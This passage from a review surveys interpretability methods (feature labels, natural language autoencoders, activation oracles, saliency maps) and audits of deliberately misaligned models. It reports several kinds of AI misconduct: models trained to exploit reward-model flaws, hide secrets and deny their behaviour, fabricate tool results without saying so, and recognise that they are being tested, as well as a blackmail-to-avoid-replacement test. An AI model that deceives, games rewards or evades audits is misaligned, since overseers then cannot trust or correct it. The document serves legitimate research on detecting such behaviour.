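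Guo and colleagues removed single features in four pairs of models and autoencoders and checked whether the model's support for an answer rose or fell. Predictions of the direction based on gradients were correct in 91–97% of cases, while those based on how each feature's activity varied with the output were correct in only 17–35%. The latter used only the last token of the prompt, so they predicted no change for a feature that was active only earlier, which may help explain why they did worse than guessing. The study tested statistical scores rather than written labels, but labels based on the passages that activate a feature depend on the same kind of evidence.

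Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions to test the effects of labelled neurons directly. Given "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 XL should continue with 2024. If a group of neurons carries the year, swapping in their activity for the year 2000 should make the model answer 2001. They ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. In most of these tests, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen because their activity closely tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the model contained suitable neurons that choosing by label had missed.

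One solution is to write labels from a feature's effects. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of doing this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. The first, which takes less compute, multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for possible next tokens, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The second artificially strengthens the feature on sample text and lists the tokens whose scores change most. A language model then turns either list into a label.

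One feature was active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but strengthening it made the model write about war. Neither observation fully describes the feature, but together they suggest that it promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each label in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote sentences that should or should not activate the feature according to the label, and the label passed if the first group activated it more on average. In the output test, the researchers strengthened the feature while the model wrote text, and a judge tried to use the label to tell that text from two sets produced with other features. Labels based on activating passages usually did better on the input test, and labels based on the feature's effects did better on the output test. For autoencoder features in Gemma-2, the judge chose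 correctly 49% of the time with the standard labels and 55–57% with the output-based ones, compared with 33% for guessing. Combining both kinds of evidence generally worked best.

Even the best labels often failed the output test, which the researchers describe as fairly noisy. The test also measures a feature's effect when it is unusually strong at every token, which may differ from its normal effect. Output-based labels are also limited because a feature that tracks a word's position may not favour any particular words.

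### Labels as cheap hypotheses

The best argument for automatic labels is that they let researchers find candidates for further testing with little effort, since nobody could study 307,200 neurons by hand. Even the label with 20% precision is useful for this, because a token that fits it is 200 times as likely to activate the feature as a random token. Huang and colleagues accept that labels can help researchers explore hypotheses, but they advise anyone who uses labels to make decisions to find out the labels' error rates first.

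The defence requires someone to run the further tests. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using pairs of pictures that differed in one known detail. For example, if a group of features stands for striped bellies, changing a bird's belly from plain to striped should activate at least one of them. Their measures reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones, while the existing measures they tried did not.

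The labels also have to be good enough to find the right candidates. In Huang and colleagues' causal tests, neurons chosen by label were mostly no better than random ones. But those were early labels for single neurons in an old model, and labels that include evidence about outputs may do better.

A search of feature labels provides much weaker evidence when it finds nothing than when it finds a candidate. If an auditor searches for "deception" and finds 30 features, further tests can eliminate the irrelevant ones. If the search finds none, the model may still have a relevant feature with a vague or incorrect label, or no label at all. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that up to 29% of the features in some Gemma-2 autoencoders were never active on the text used to label them, so the standard procedure had no activations to describe. They tested a sample of these inactive features with prompts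 generated from output-based evidence, and activated 62% of those from the model's main stream of activations and 9% of those from another part of the network.

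## Descriptions of activations tested by reconstruction

A natural language autoencoder writes a new description, in ordinary English, of each activation an auditor wants to examine, whereas a search through feature labels can find only what someone has labelled. Nobody knows the correct description, so a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the text. The closer the result is to the original, the better the description scores. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) and used it to audit Claude models before release. The score doesn't depend on how convincing a reader finds the text, but a description can score well even if most of its claims are false.

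### From activation to text and back

The method uses three copies of one language model. The first, the target, stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second, the verbaliser, receives a single activation from a middle or late layer of the target. The researchers insert the activation into a fixed prompt in place of a word, and the verbaliser generates a description of it in four or five short passages. The third, the reconstructor, receives the description but not the activation or the original text, and outputs an estimate of the activation.

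If h is the activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, the error is the squared distance between them:

error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns to reduce this error directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

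Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than guessing the average every time, and a score of 1 means they are perfect. The autoencoders for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Training needs a warm start, because a verbaliser that has never seen an activation in place of a word writes nonsense. The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet stopped. Claude saw only the text, so its summaries are guesses about the target model's internal state. The researchers then trained the verbaliser to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage alone, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance. A penalty in later training keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style of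 these summaries.

### Why false sentences can score well

The score compares only the original and reconstructed activations, so it doesn't measure whether the description matches the text or the target's computation. If the verbaliser consistently swapped "France" and "Spain" in its descriptions, the reconstructor would learn the swap and the score would be just as high. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, or their meaning to relate to the activation. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved.

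Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found private codes of this kind in small models that read artificial stories and marketplace listings whose facts were all known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to rely on some false wording. When Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor, the share of the coded wording that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still affected it.

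Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in the Claude autoencoders. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but weaker evidence against false content, because a paraphrase of a false sentence is also false, and the swap between France and Spain would remain after translation.

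Another experiment tested how much the warm start matters. Researchers trained two autoencoders for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's usual summaries and the other from summaries in which they had told Claude to make every statement false. After full training, the autoencoder that started from false summaries explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for the other. But 99.3% of its claims were implausible, by which the researchers mean untrue of the text, not unconvincing to a reader.

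Training hardly corrected the false start, raising the share of plausible claims from 0.08% to 0.7%. With the usual start, the share fell from 21% to 7.6%. Training did remove content that was the same in every description. When the researchers ended each starting summary with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. The repeated sentence couldn't help the reconstructor tell activations apart, but a false statement can if it varies with the text.

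The experiment used one fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's setup. Claude tended to quote the last word of the snippet correctly even when told to invent everything else, which may account for much of the score. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's summaries, which describes the last word, still reached 0.67.

### What Anthropic learned from the descriptions

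Descriptions with many errors have still helped researchers find real faults. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language of the answer well before Claude began writing in it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. One prompt referred to vodka, but the descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language.

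The researchers also tested a description by editing it. They gave Claude the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description at the line break suggested that Claude planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words such as "carrots", which became "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them, Δ, to Claude's real activation:

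new activation = h + α‖h‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the other endings were incoherent, and replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The description was also partly invented. It quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt.

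Adding "mouse" to an activation might simply make the word more likely, so a second experiment avoided naming the desired output. Claude had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description increased odd answers more than a random change to the activation did. This is stronger evidence that the description identified something Claude used, although the original behaviour depended on small details of the setup and did not appear through Anthropic's public interface.

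In a third test, an AI auditor investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. They had trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study of flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and then taught it to exploit those flaws. The model put chocolate in recipes, for example, because the study listed this as something reward models prefer. It had many such habits, and the auditor had to find the motive behind them. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that an auditor without access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it.

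The autoencoder's own training data did not mention the Oxford study, but its verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model and so had the same knowledge in its weights. A description that named the study might have drawn on that knowledge more than on the activation. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* found that methods that put activations into words can pass existing benchmarks without access to the target model's internals, and it raises the same concern about them. An auditor who only wants a lead may not care where it came from, but the source matters more to someone who wants to know what the model was representing at a particular moment.

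### How many of the claims are false

To measure the errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into claims and check them against the text. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims that named a person or thing and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a real collection that the text did not mention. The overall rate of false claims stayed about the same during training.

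Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked descriptions from the autoencoders that Anthropic had released for four open models. Between 76% and 93% of the assertions in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. For example, one text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a description from a Qwen autoencoder gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell instead.

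The descriptions still conveyed a good deal about a passage's subject, but they usually got names wrong. A separate language model that read only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten options 97–99% of the time.

Lek and colleagues also repeated the training on three models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. Their measure of confabulation combines false or unsupported assertions with writing defects, such as repetition and unfinished sentences. The correlations also compare stages of the same training runs, in which many things change together, so they don't show that better reconstruction causes more confabulation. But more training did not make the descriptions more truthful, which is consistent with the decline in the warm-start experiment. Anthropic found a flat rate, but with different models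 and a different judge.

Most specific claims may have little effect on the score. Dingeto took descriptions from an autoencoder released for Qwen2.5-7B, changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time, and found that only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. Paraphrasing the whole description did little harm, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction. This suggests that the score depends mostly on the general subject. The 2% is a lower bound, because in a control the test detected only 28% of the topics that the activation was known to contain.

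### Changing what training rewards

If most claims don't affect the reward, a better reward might produce better descriptions. Lek and colleagues begin with information that the usual reward does not capture. In their example, an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). It points right, and a description correctly states that it is horizontal.

This rules out two of the four directions but doesn't improve the expected score. Suppose the reconstructor guesses right. The squared error is 0 if the activation points right, 4 if it points left, and 2 if it points up or down. The average error is therefore:

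without the description: (0 + 4 + 2 + 2) ÷ 4 = 2

with the description: (0 + 4) ÷ 2 = 2

Any other guess of the same length also has an average error of 2. Because the two remaining directions cancel out, the information that the activation is horizontal doesn't improve the reconstructor's best single guess, so the verbaliser gets no reward for including it.

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. Suppose the noisy copy, after rescaling, is at (0.55, 0.5), between right and up. At the noise level in the example, the activation has about a 51% chance of pointing right and a 44% chance of pointing up. Without the description, the best estimate lies between the two, with a squared error of about 0.44. Knowing that the activation is horizontal rules out up,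 so the estimate moves close to the true direction. The error falls below 0.01, and the verbaliser now earns a reward for the description.

The example does not show why Flow-NLA should reduce confabulation, since a false statement could also help to remove noise. Lek and colleagues acknowledge this and treat it as a question for experiment. They found a clear reduction in the share of assertions that were unsupported or contradicted:

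| Target model | Anthropic's released version | Standard training, repeated | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The new descriptions were about as informative as the old ones, but even the best version contained more unsupported or contradicted assertions than supported ones. A language model did all the judging.

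In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded true claims directly, using Claude to check the descriptions against the text and its likely continuations. When they did this throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims, mainly by becoming vague. For a notice about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the standard autoencoder's description wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The description from the autoencoder trained with the extra reward referred to an "academic event or presentation announcement" and named no university.

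Adding the reward for only a final 50 steps, after 500 steps of normal training, made claims about the text considerably more accurate and the writing only slightly vaguer. The judge is told to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, because it can't check them. A reader who sees that a description is right about the text may trust its claims about the model's inner state more, although the extra reward did nothing to make those claims more accurate.

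### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, not whether the description is right about what the activation does in the model.

They imagine a description with two parts. The first is that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to rebuild the activation, the second can be deleted or replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score need not change. In practice the new words would probably shift the reconstruction a little, but the score would still depend on how closely it matched the original activation, not on whether the claim was true.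 Suppressing the activation could distinguish the two claims, because it should make the model blunter only if the activation serves to soften bad news.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that true claims help the reconstructor more than false ones. Deleting true claims from a description increased the error more than deleting false ones, though the effect was noisy. Deleting false claims related to the text also increased the error more than deleting unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld think this suggests that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject, and that true claims help more because they are usually the closest.

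Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the distinction by scoring descriptions by how accurately the reconstructor recovered the activation from them. For activations from 40 conversations with a Qwen model, the right description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It won only 60.2% of comparisons against copies of itself with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". These comparisons covered 35 conversations, and the uncertainty range of 47% to 73% includes chance. Lightly paraphrasing a description without changing any claim increased the error by 1.78 degrees on average, compared with 0.06 degrees for changing a single claim.

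These results support Šekrst and Geld, but the 60.2% may be too pessimistic. Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true, but Lek and colleagues found that 93% of assertions from the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder were unsupported or contradicted. If "trademark" was already wrong, there was no reason to expect it to produce a better reconstruction than "copyright".

Anthropic's researchers do not treat a good reconstruction as proof either. They read descriptions for themes, give more weight to claims that recur at several positions in the text, which they found were more likely to be true, and look for independent evidence before relying on a finding. In one case, Claude had to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked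 out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result. The researchers then used an attribution graph, which estimates how much individual features contribute to an output, and found features for an answer ending in 91 that were active before Claude called the tool.

This practice answers Šekrst and Geld well where independent evidence is available, because the description then only has to suggest what to look for. Reading for themes and repetition is weaker protection because neighbouring activations contain much of the same information, so a verbaliser that misdescribes one may misdescribe the next in the same way. Šekrst and Geld also object that independent evidence is hardest to find for the behaviour that worries auditors most, such as a hidden goal. They propose listing the identifying and descriptive parts separately, and testing a sample of the descriptive claims by changing the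 activation and observing what the model does.

### Claims about what the model is thinking

Nearly all the measured errors concern the input text. Lek and colleagues left out claims about hidden computation, and Denamganaï changed only claims that could be checked against the conversation. A claim that the model suspects a trick cannot be checked against any text, and the error rate for such claims could be higher or lower than the rate for quotations.

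Anthropic's most prominent use of the method depends on claims of this kind. In one safety test, Claude had the chance to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. Claude declined without mentioning any suspicion, but a description of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." According to Anthropic, descriptions for 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, showed signs that Claude knew it was being tested, compared with those for less than 1% of real conversations on its website.

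Claude's beliefs cannot be observed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed when those beliefs should have changed. It was generally higher in tests than in real use. It rose when they strengthened a direction associated with being tested and fell when they weakened it. It tended to fall or stay the same when they rewrote test questions to look more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but point out that it could be responding to the artificial style of the prompt or the format of a benchmark. A model can detect that a question looks like an exam question without believing that its answer has no consequences.

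Bazzani and Mossing built two tests in which at least part of the model's actual process was known. In the first, Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a symbol beside each correct option, then a question with the symbol beside a wrong one. When it chose the marked option, it would sometimes have answered correctly without the symbol and sometimes have made the same mistake. A judge tried to distinguish these cases using the descriptions. The judge's success stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and changes that helped on most other tests did not help here. Activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. That would also fit Karvonen and colleagues' finding that these descriptions did not improve predictions of how models respond to edited prompts.

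In the second test, Qwen had to look up a fact with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases where it invented a result without disclosing it. Some descriptions of the invented passage contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggested that Qwen represented the result as fake. The judge found such signs in only about 1% of descriptions from transcripts without inventions. The results varied too much between training runs to compare autoencoders. The activation may also have carried information about the tool's failure, in which case the verbaliser could have inferred that the record was fake even if Qwen had not.

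## Models with a cause planted by researchers

Bazzani and Mossing knew part of what Qwen was doing because they had set up the situation themselves. Researchers can go further and train a particular flaw, secret or goal into a model, then give investigators an explanation tool and check whether they find the planted cause. There is no answer key for an ordinary model, but these researchers know at least one true cause of their model's behaviour.

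### Cues hidden in images

Suppose a cancer centre stamps the date on its X-rays. Most of its patients have cancer, so a network could learn to look for the stamp instead of tumours. But adding a stamp to every cancer image doesn't guarantee that the network uses it, because the network could still rely on the tumours. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) criticises earlier tests of saliency maps for overlooking this. One of those tests, in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), found that some methods were more likely than others to mark unimportant parts of an image as important.

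Zhou and colleagues solve the problem by making everything except the stamp useless. They keep each image's label with probability r and switch it otherwise, so the best accuracy a network can expect without the stamp is

highest expected accuracy = max(r, 1 − r)

The researchers then stamp only the images whose new label is "cancer". At r = 0.5, a network that ignores the stamp can be right at most 50% of the time, so one that is right 95% of the time must be using it. A faithful map should therefore give nearly all of its score to the stamped area.

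The experiments used photographs of similar bird species and five kinds of edit, including watermarks, blurring and changes of brightness. About 70 of the 100 networks were more than 95% accurate. None of the five saliency methods consistently gave nearly all of the score to the edited area. SHAP did best, averaging 69%, but the edited areas covered 40% of the image on average, so random scores would have reached about 40%. A network with 95% accuracy might still respond slightly to the rest of the image, but this is unlikely to explain all of the remaining 31%.

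*AttributionLab* (2023) uses a fully synthetic setup instead, which makes the right answer more certain but is less like the networks people deploy.

These tests assume that someone knows which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a cue that the user does not suspect. They took X-rays of hands or knees, or photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images in one class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other images changed the network's prediction to that class more than 85% of the time.

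When the image contained a visible cue, the saliency maps could show that a network relied on it, though they did worse with the blur. On images without the cue, the maps did not conclusively distinguish networks that relied on it from normal ones. The maps also sometimes made a normal network appear to rely on a cue that it ignored.

The maps may still be faithful despite the second result, because if an X-ray has no hospital tag, a faithful map of that prediction has no tag to highlight. An engineer could therefore look through many accurate maps and miss the fault. The measurements use the structural similarity index that Binder and colleagues criticised, so the exact values are uncertain.

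Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw saliency maps, some saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, and some saw scores from TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user specifies. A control group saw only the predictions.

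None of the explanations helped participants who had not heard about possible cues. Among those who had, only TCAV showed evidence of a benefit, and only for visible cues. Since TCAV requires someone to name the concept first, it cannot help with a cue that nobody has thought of. But *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) used a different measure and argued that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues. A measurable difference between explanations might still be too subtle for a person to notice, though.

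### How activation oracles learn to answer

The cause researchers plant in a language model is often a secret. One tool for finding it is an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. A user can ask an oracle something specific, such as whether the model is hiding a word, while a natural language autoencoder writes a general description.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to examine. They put placeholders in the copy's prompt and, after its second layer, add an activation from the original model at each one. If h is the copy's own activation and v is the one from the original model, the result is

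new activation = h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added part the same length as h, whatever the length of v. The researchers then train the copy on about a million examples. In some, it answers questions about the instructions the original model received, such as what tone to use. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text or predicts the words just before or after the passage that produced the activations.

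None of these examples involves a secret in a model's weights, so the oracle has to generalise to find one. The main test used 20 copies of Google's Gemma-2-9B, each trained to hint at a different word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read activations. In a test with secret instructions, it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle often guesses wrong and often answers even when its confidence is low.

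### Knowing when an oracle is right

An oracle that is right a fifth of the time could still be useful if users knew which answers to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task. The paper tests each method on four oracles, using 6,000 samples per oracle that combine 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the model and three questions for the oracle.

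The table shows the range across the four oracles. Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | Separation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |
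| The probability it gives to the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| The probability it gives to its answer | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Agreement among 20 answers to the same question | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Its scores for a list of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |

The confidence levels that the oracles wrote were useless. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote 100% for essentially every answer but was right only 22% of the time. A reader who trusted these numbers would be worse off than one who saw none.

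Scoring a list of possible words worked best. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers were words outside the list, such as "secret" or "password". When the oracle had to choose from the list in those same cases, it chose the right word 32–48% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. So the oracle often had useful information that its written answer left out. But an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such list.

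The 6,000 samples cover only 20 words, and accuracy varied about tenfold between words. Torrielli and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on random selections of the words, and the methods almost always ranked in the same order.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) kept an answer to the secret-word task only if at least eight of ten samples agreed on it. Accuracy rose from 46.6% for all answers to 94.3% for those kept, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter, so it also discarded more than half of the correct answers. The filter may suit an auditor who wants a few reliable leads, but it is a poor way to show that a model has no secret.

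### Reading the state or recovering the text

Oracles can also give answers that are too vague to check. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested oracles for Qwen3 models on new tasks and classified 49.4% of 77 answers as vague or generic. More specific answers were often false. When a model was working out how many ways plates could go around a table, the oracle correctly described the problem as one about arrangements, but referred to the letters in "BANANA" instead of plates. In another test, an oracle predicted "10" and "12" for every arithmetic problem, including one whose answer was −8,369.

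Correct answers can also mislead. An oracle may reconstruct the text and answer from that, because more than half of its training examples teach it to recover nearby words. If it reports that a model is unsure about modular arithmetic, it may only have recovered the words "modular arithmetic". An overseer who already has the text learns nothing from such an answer.

Jakkli and colleagues tested this with pairs of problems. One problem might give a swimming pool's length and width, while the other gave only its area. They found 54 phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared in the model's reasoning about both versions. The model's state should have differed between the two, because one version lacked necessary information, but the oracle gave the same classification for both in 53 of the 54 cases. Perhaps the oracle relied on the words, or perhaps the activations at those positions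 contained little about the missing information.

Another result suggests that oracles can detect more than what is apparent in the text. The researchers added a "pirate" direction to a model's activations, and the oracle detected it even when it was too weak for another language model to detect any change in the first model's writing.

A planted secret removes much of this uncertainty. The secret word never appears in the text, so an oracle that only reconstructs the text cannot find it. But when the secret is a fact about the world, an oracle may already know it. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle whether a Qwen model was hiding information about topics that China censors. The oracle sometimes revealed more without the model's activations than with them, so its answers could be true without coming from those activations.

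Bauer and colleagues reduced vagueness and hallucination in an oracle's answers by changing its training data. They split a model's chain of thought in two and trained the oracle to answer questions about the second part from activations in the first, choosing questions that the text of the first part did not easily answer. They describe the capability gains as marginal, and the new oracles still hallucinate frequently.

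They also think some earlier results were too pessimistic. In a test of whether a user's opinion had influenced a model, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But its probability of answering "Yes" was higher when the opinion had influenced the model, with a separation of 0.83. The bias toward "No" may not explain all of the earlier failures, since Jakkli and colleagues also measured separation and found only 0.60 on their own version of the task.

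### Blind spots and favourite words

An auditor who suspects one particular model might train an oracle on that model's activations, expecting the oracle to read that model especially well. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can make the oracle less accurate. They trained oracles on Qwen3-8B models that were each hiding one of five words. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for those trained on a model hiding the same word.

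The specialist oracles still contained the information, since a simple classifier could identify the hidden word from their internal activations. Removing what they had learned in some middle layers also made them more likely to output the word. One possible explanation is that the secret was present in every training example, so it never helped the oracle tell one example from another. Every oracle did worse on models that refused to discuss their secret at all, and the differences were smaller for those models. All the experiments used one base model.

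A tool can also find the right word for the wrong reason. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used a natural language autoencoder to describe the difference between the activations of a model with a secret word and those of the original model. The descriptions often named the secret. But for Qwen2.5-7B, the word "book" also appeared in 40% of the results for models with a different secret.

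Suppose an auditor knows that a model is hiding one of 20 equally likely words, and that "book" always appears when it is the secret. If it also appears 40% of the time for each of the other 19 words, the chance that "book" is the secret after it appears is only

1 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.4) ≈ 12%

A test that used only the "book" model would have made the autoencoder look excellent. "Song" had a similar problem, but false mentions of most other words were rare. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend comparing a model's descriptions with those of other trained versions before interpreting them. The same check would make sense for oracles.

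### Audits of deliberately misaligned models

Auditing exercises are closer to what overseers do, because investigators must find an unwanted behaviour without knowing what kind it is. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden goal of exploiting flaws in its reward. People cannot repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so later studies use AI agents as investigators. Anthropic used such an agent to test its natural language autoencoder on a misaligned model.

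In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. For each behaviour, they trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour. They also trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

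An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then listed ten guesses. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | Has the model continue plain text outside a chat | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
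| Prefilling, with a helper | Forces the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Petri | Supplies conversations from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another model that writes many varied prompts for the tool. Without the helper, the three best tools did no better than ordinary chat. These tools produce more varied behaviour for the agent to examine, but none of them explains the model's internal state.

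Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the weaker method of discouraging confession. With the stronger method, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but made a difference in individual cases. On one model biased against regulating AI, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle.

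Sometimes a tool found relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. In a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads.

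The success rates reflect lenient scoring, since a run can count as successful even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. An auditor without the answer key would have to work out which guess was correct.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues got a more favourable result for tools that read activations. They trained three models to give bad medical, financial or sports advice, and graded an agent's conclusions about them from 1 to 5. The average grade was 3.18 with an activation oracle, 2.67 with a natural language autoencoder, and 1.80 for an agent that could only send prompts to the models. The last agent could use at most five prompts, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a thorough investigation by chat would find.

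### Whether planted causes resemble natural ones

A natural flaw may be harder to find than a planted one. Researchers usually plant a cause with a short, narrow round of training, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's activations. A flaw that develops gradually from many kinds of training data might be spread more widely across the activations. The image tests by Zhou and colleagues also favour strong cues, because the planted cue was the only useful information in the picture.

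Secret words planted in a model seem to leave an especially persistent trace. Blasi Núñez and colleagues could often recover them from activations at the start of the prompt, before the user's message. A model that behaves badly only in unusual circumstances might show no sign of it in those activations. Some researchers mix ordinary conversations into the training to make the traces less obvious, but nobody knows how closely the resulting flaw resembles one that arose naturally.

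Planted causes can also be harder to find in some ways. The models in *AuditBench* were trained not to confess, whereas a model with an accidental bias might reveal it in ordinary conversation. Success also depends on how researchers plant the cause. Average success across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. A tool's success rate on one set of planted causes is therefore a poor guide to its success on another, and an even poorer guide to its success on natural flaws. For example, natural language autoencoders helped to find a planted motive but did not improve predictions in *Would This Change Your Answer?*.

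Researchers can check an explanation only against what they planted. If an oracle correctly names the secret word "moon" and adds that the model is worried about revealing it, the test confirms the word but doesn't show whether the model is worried.

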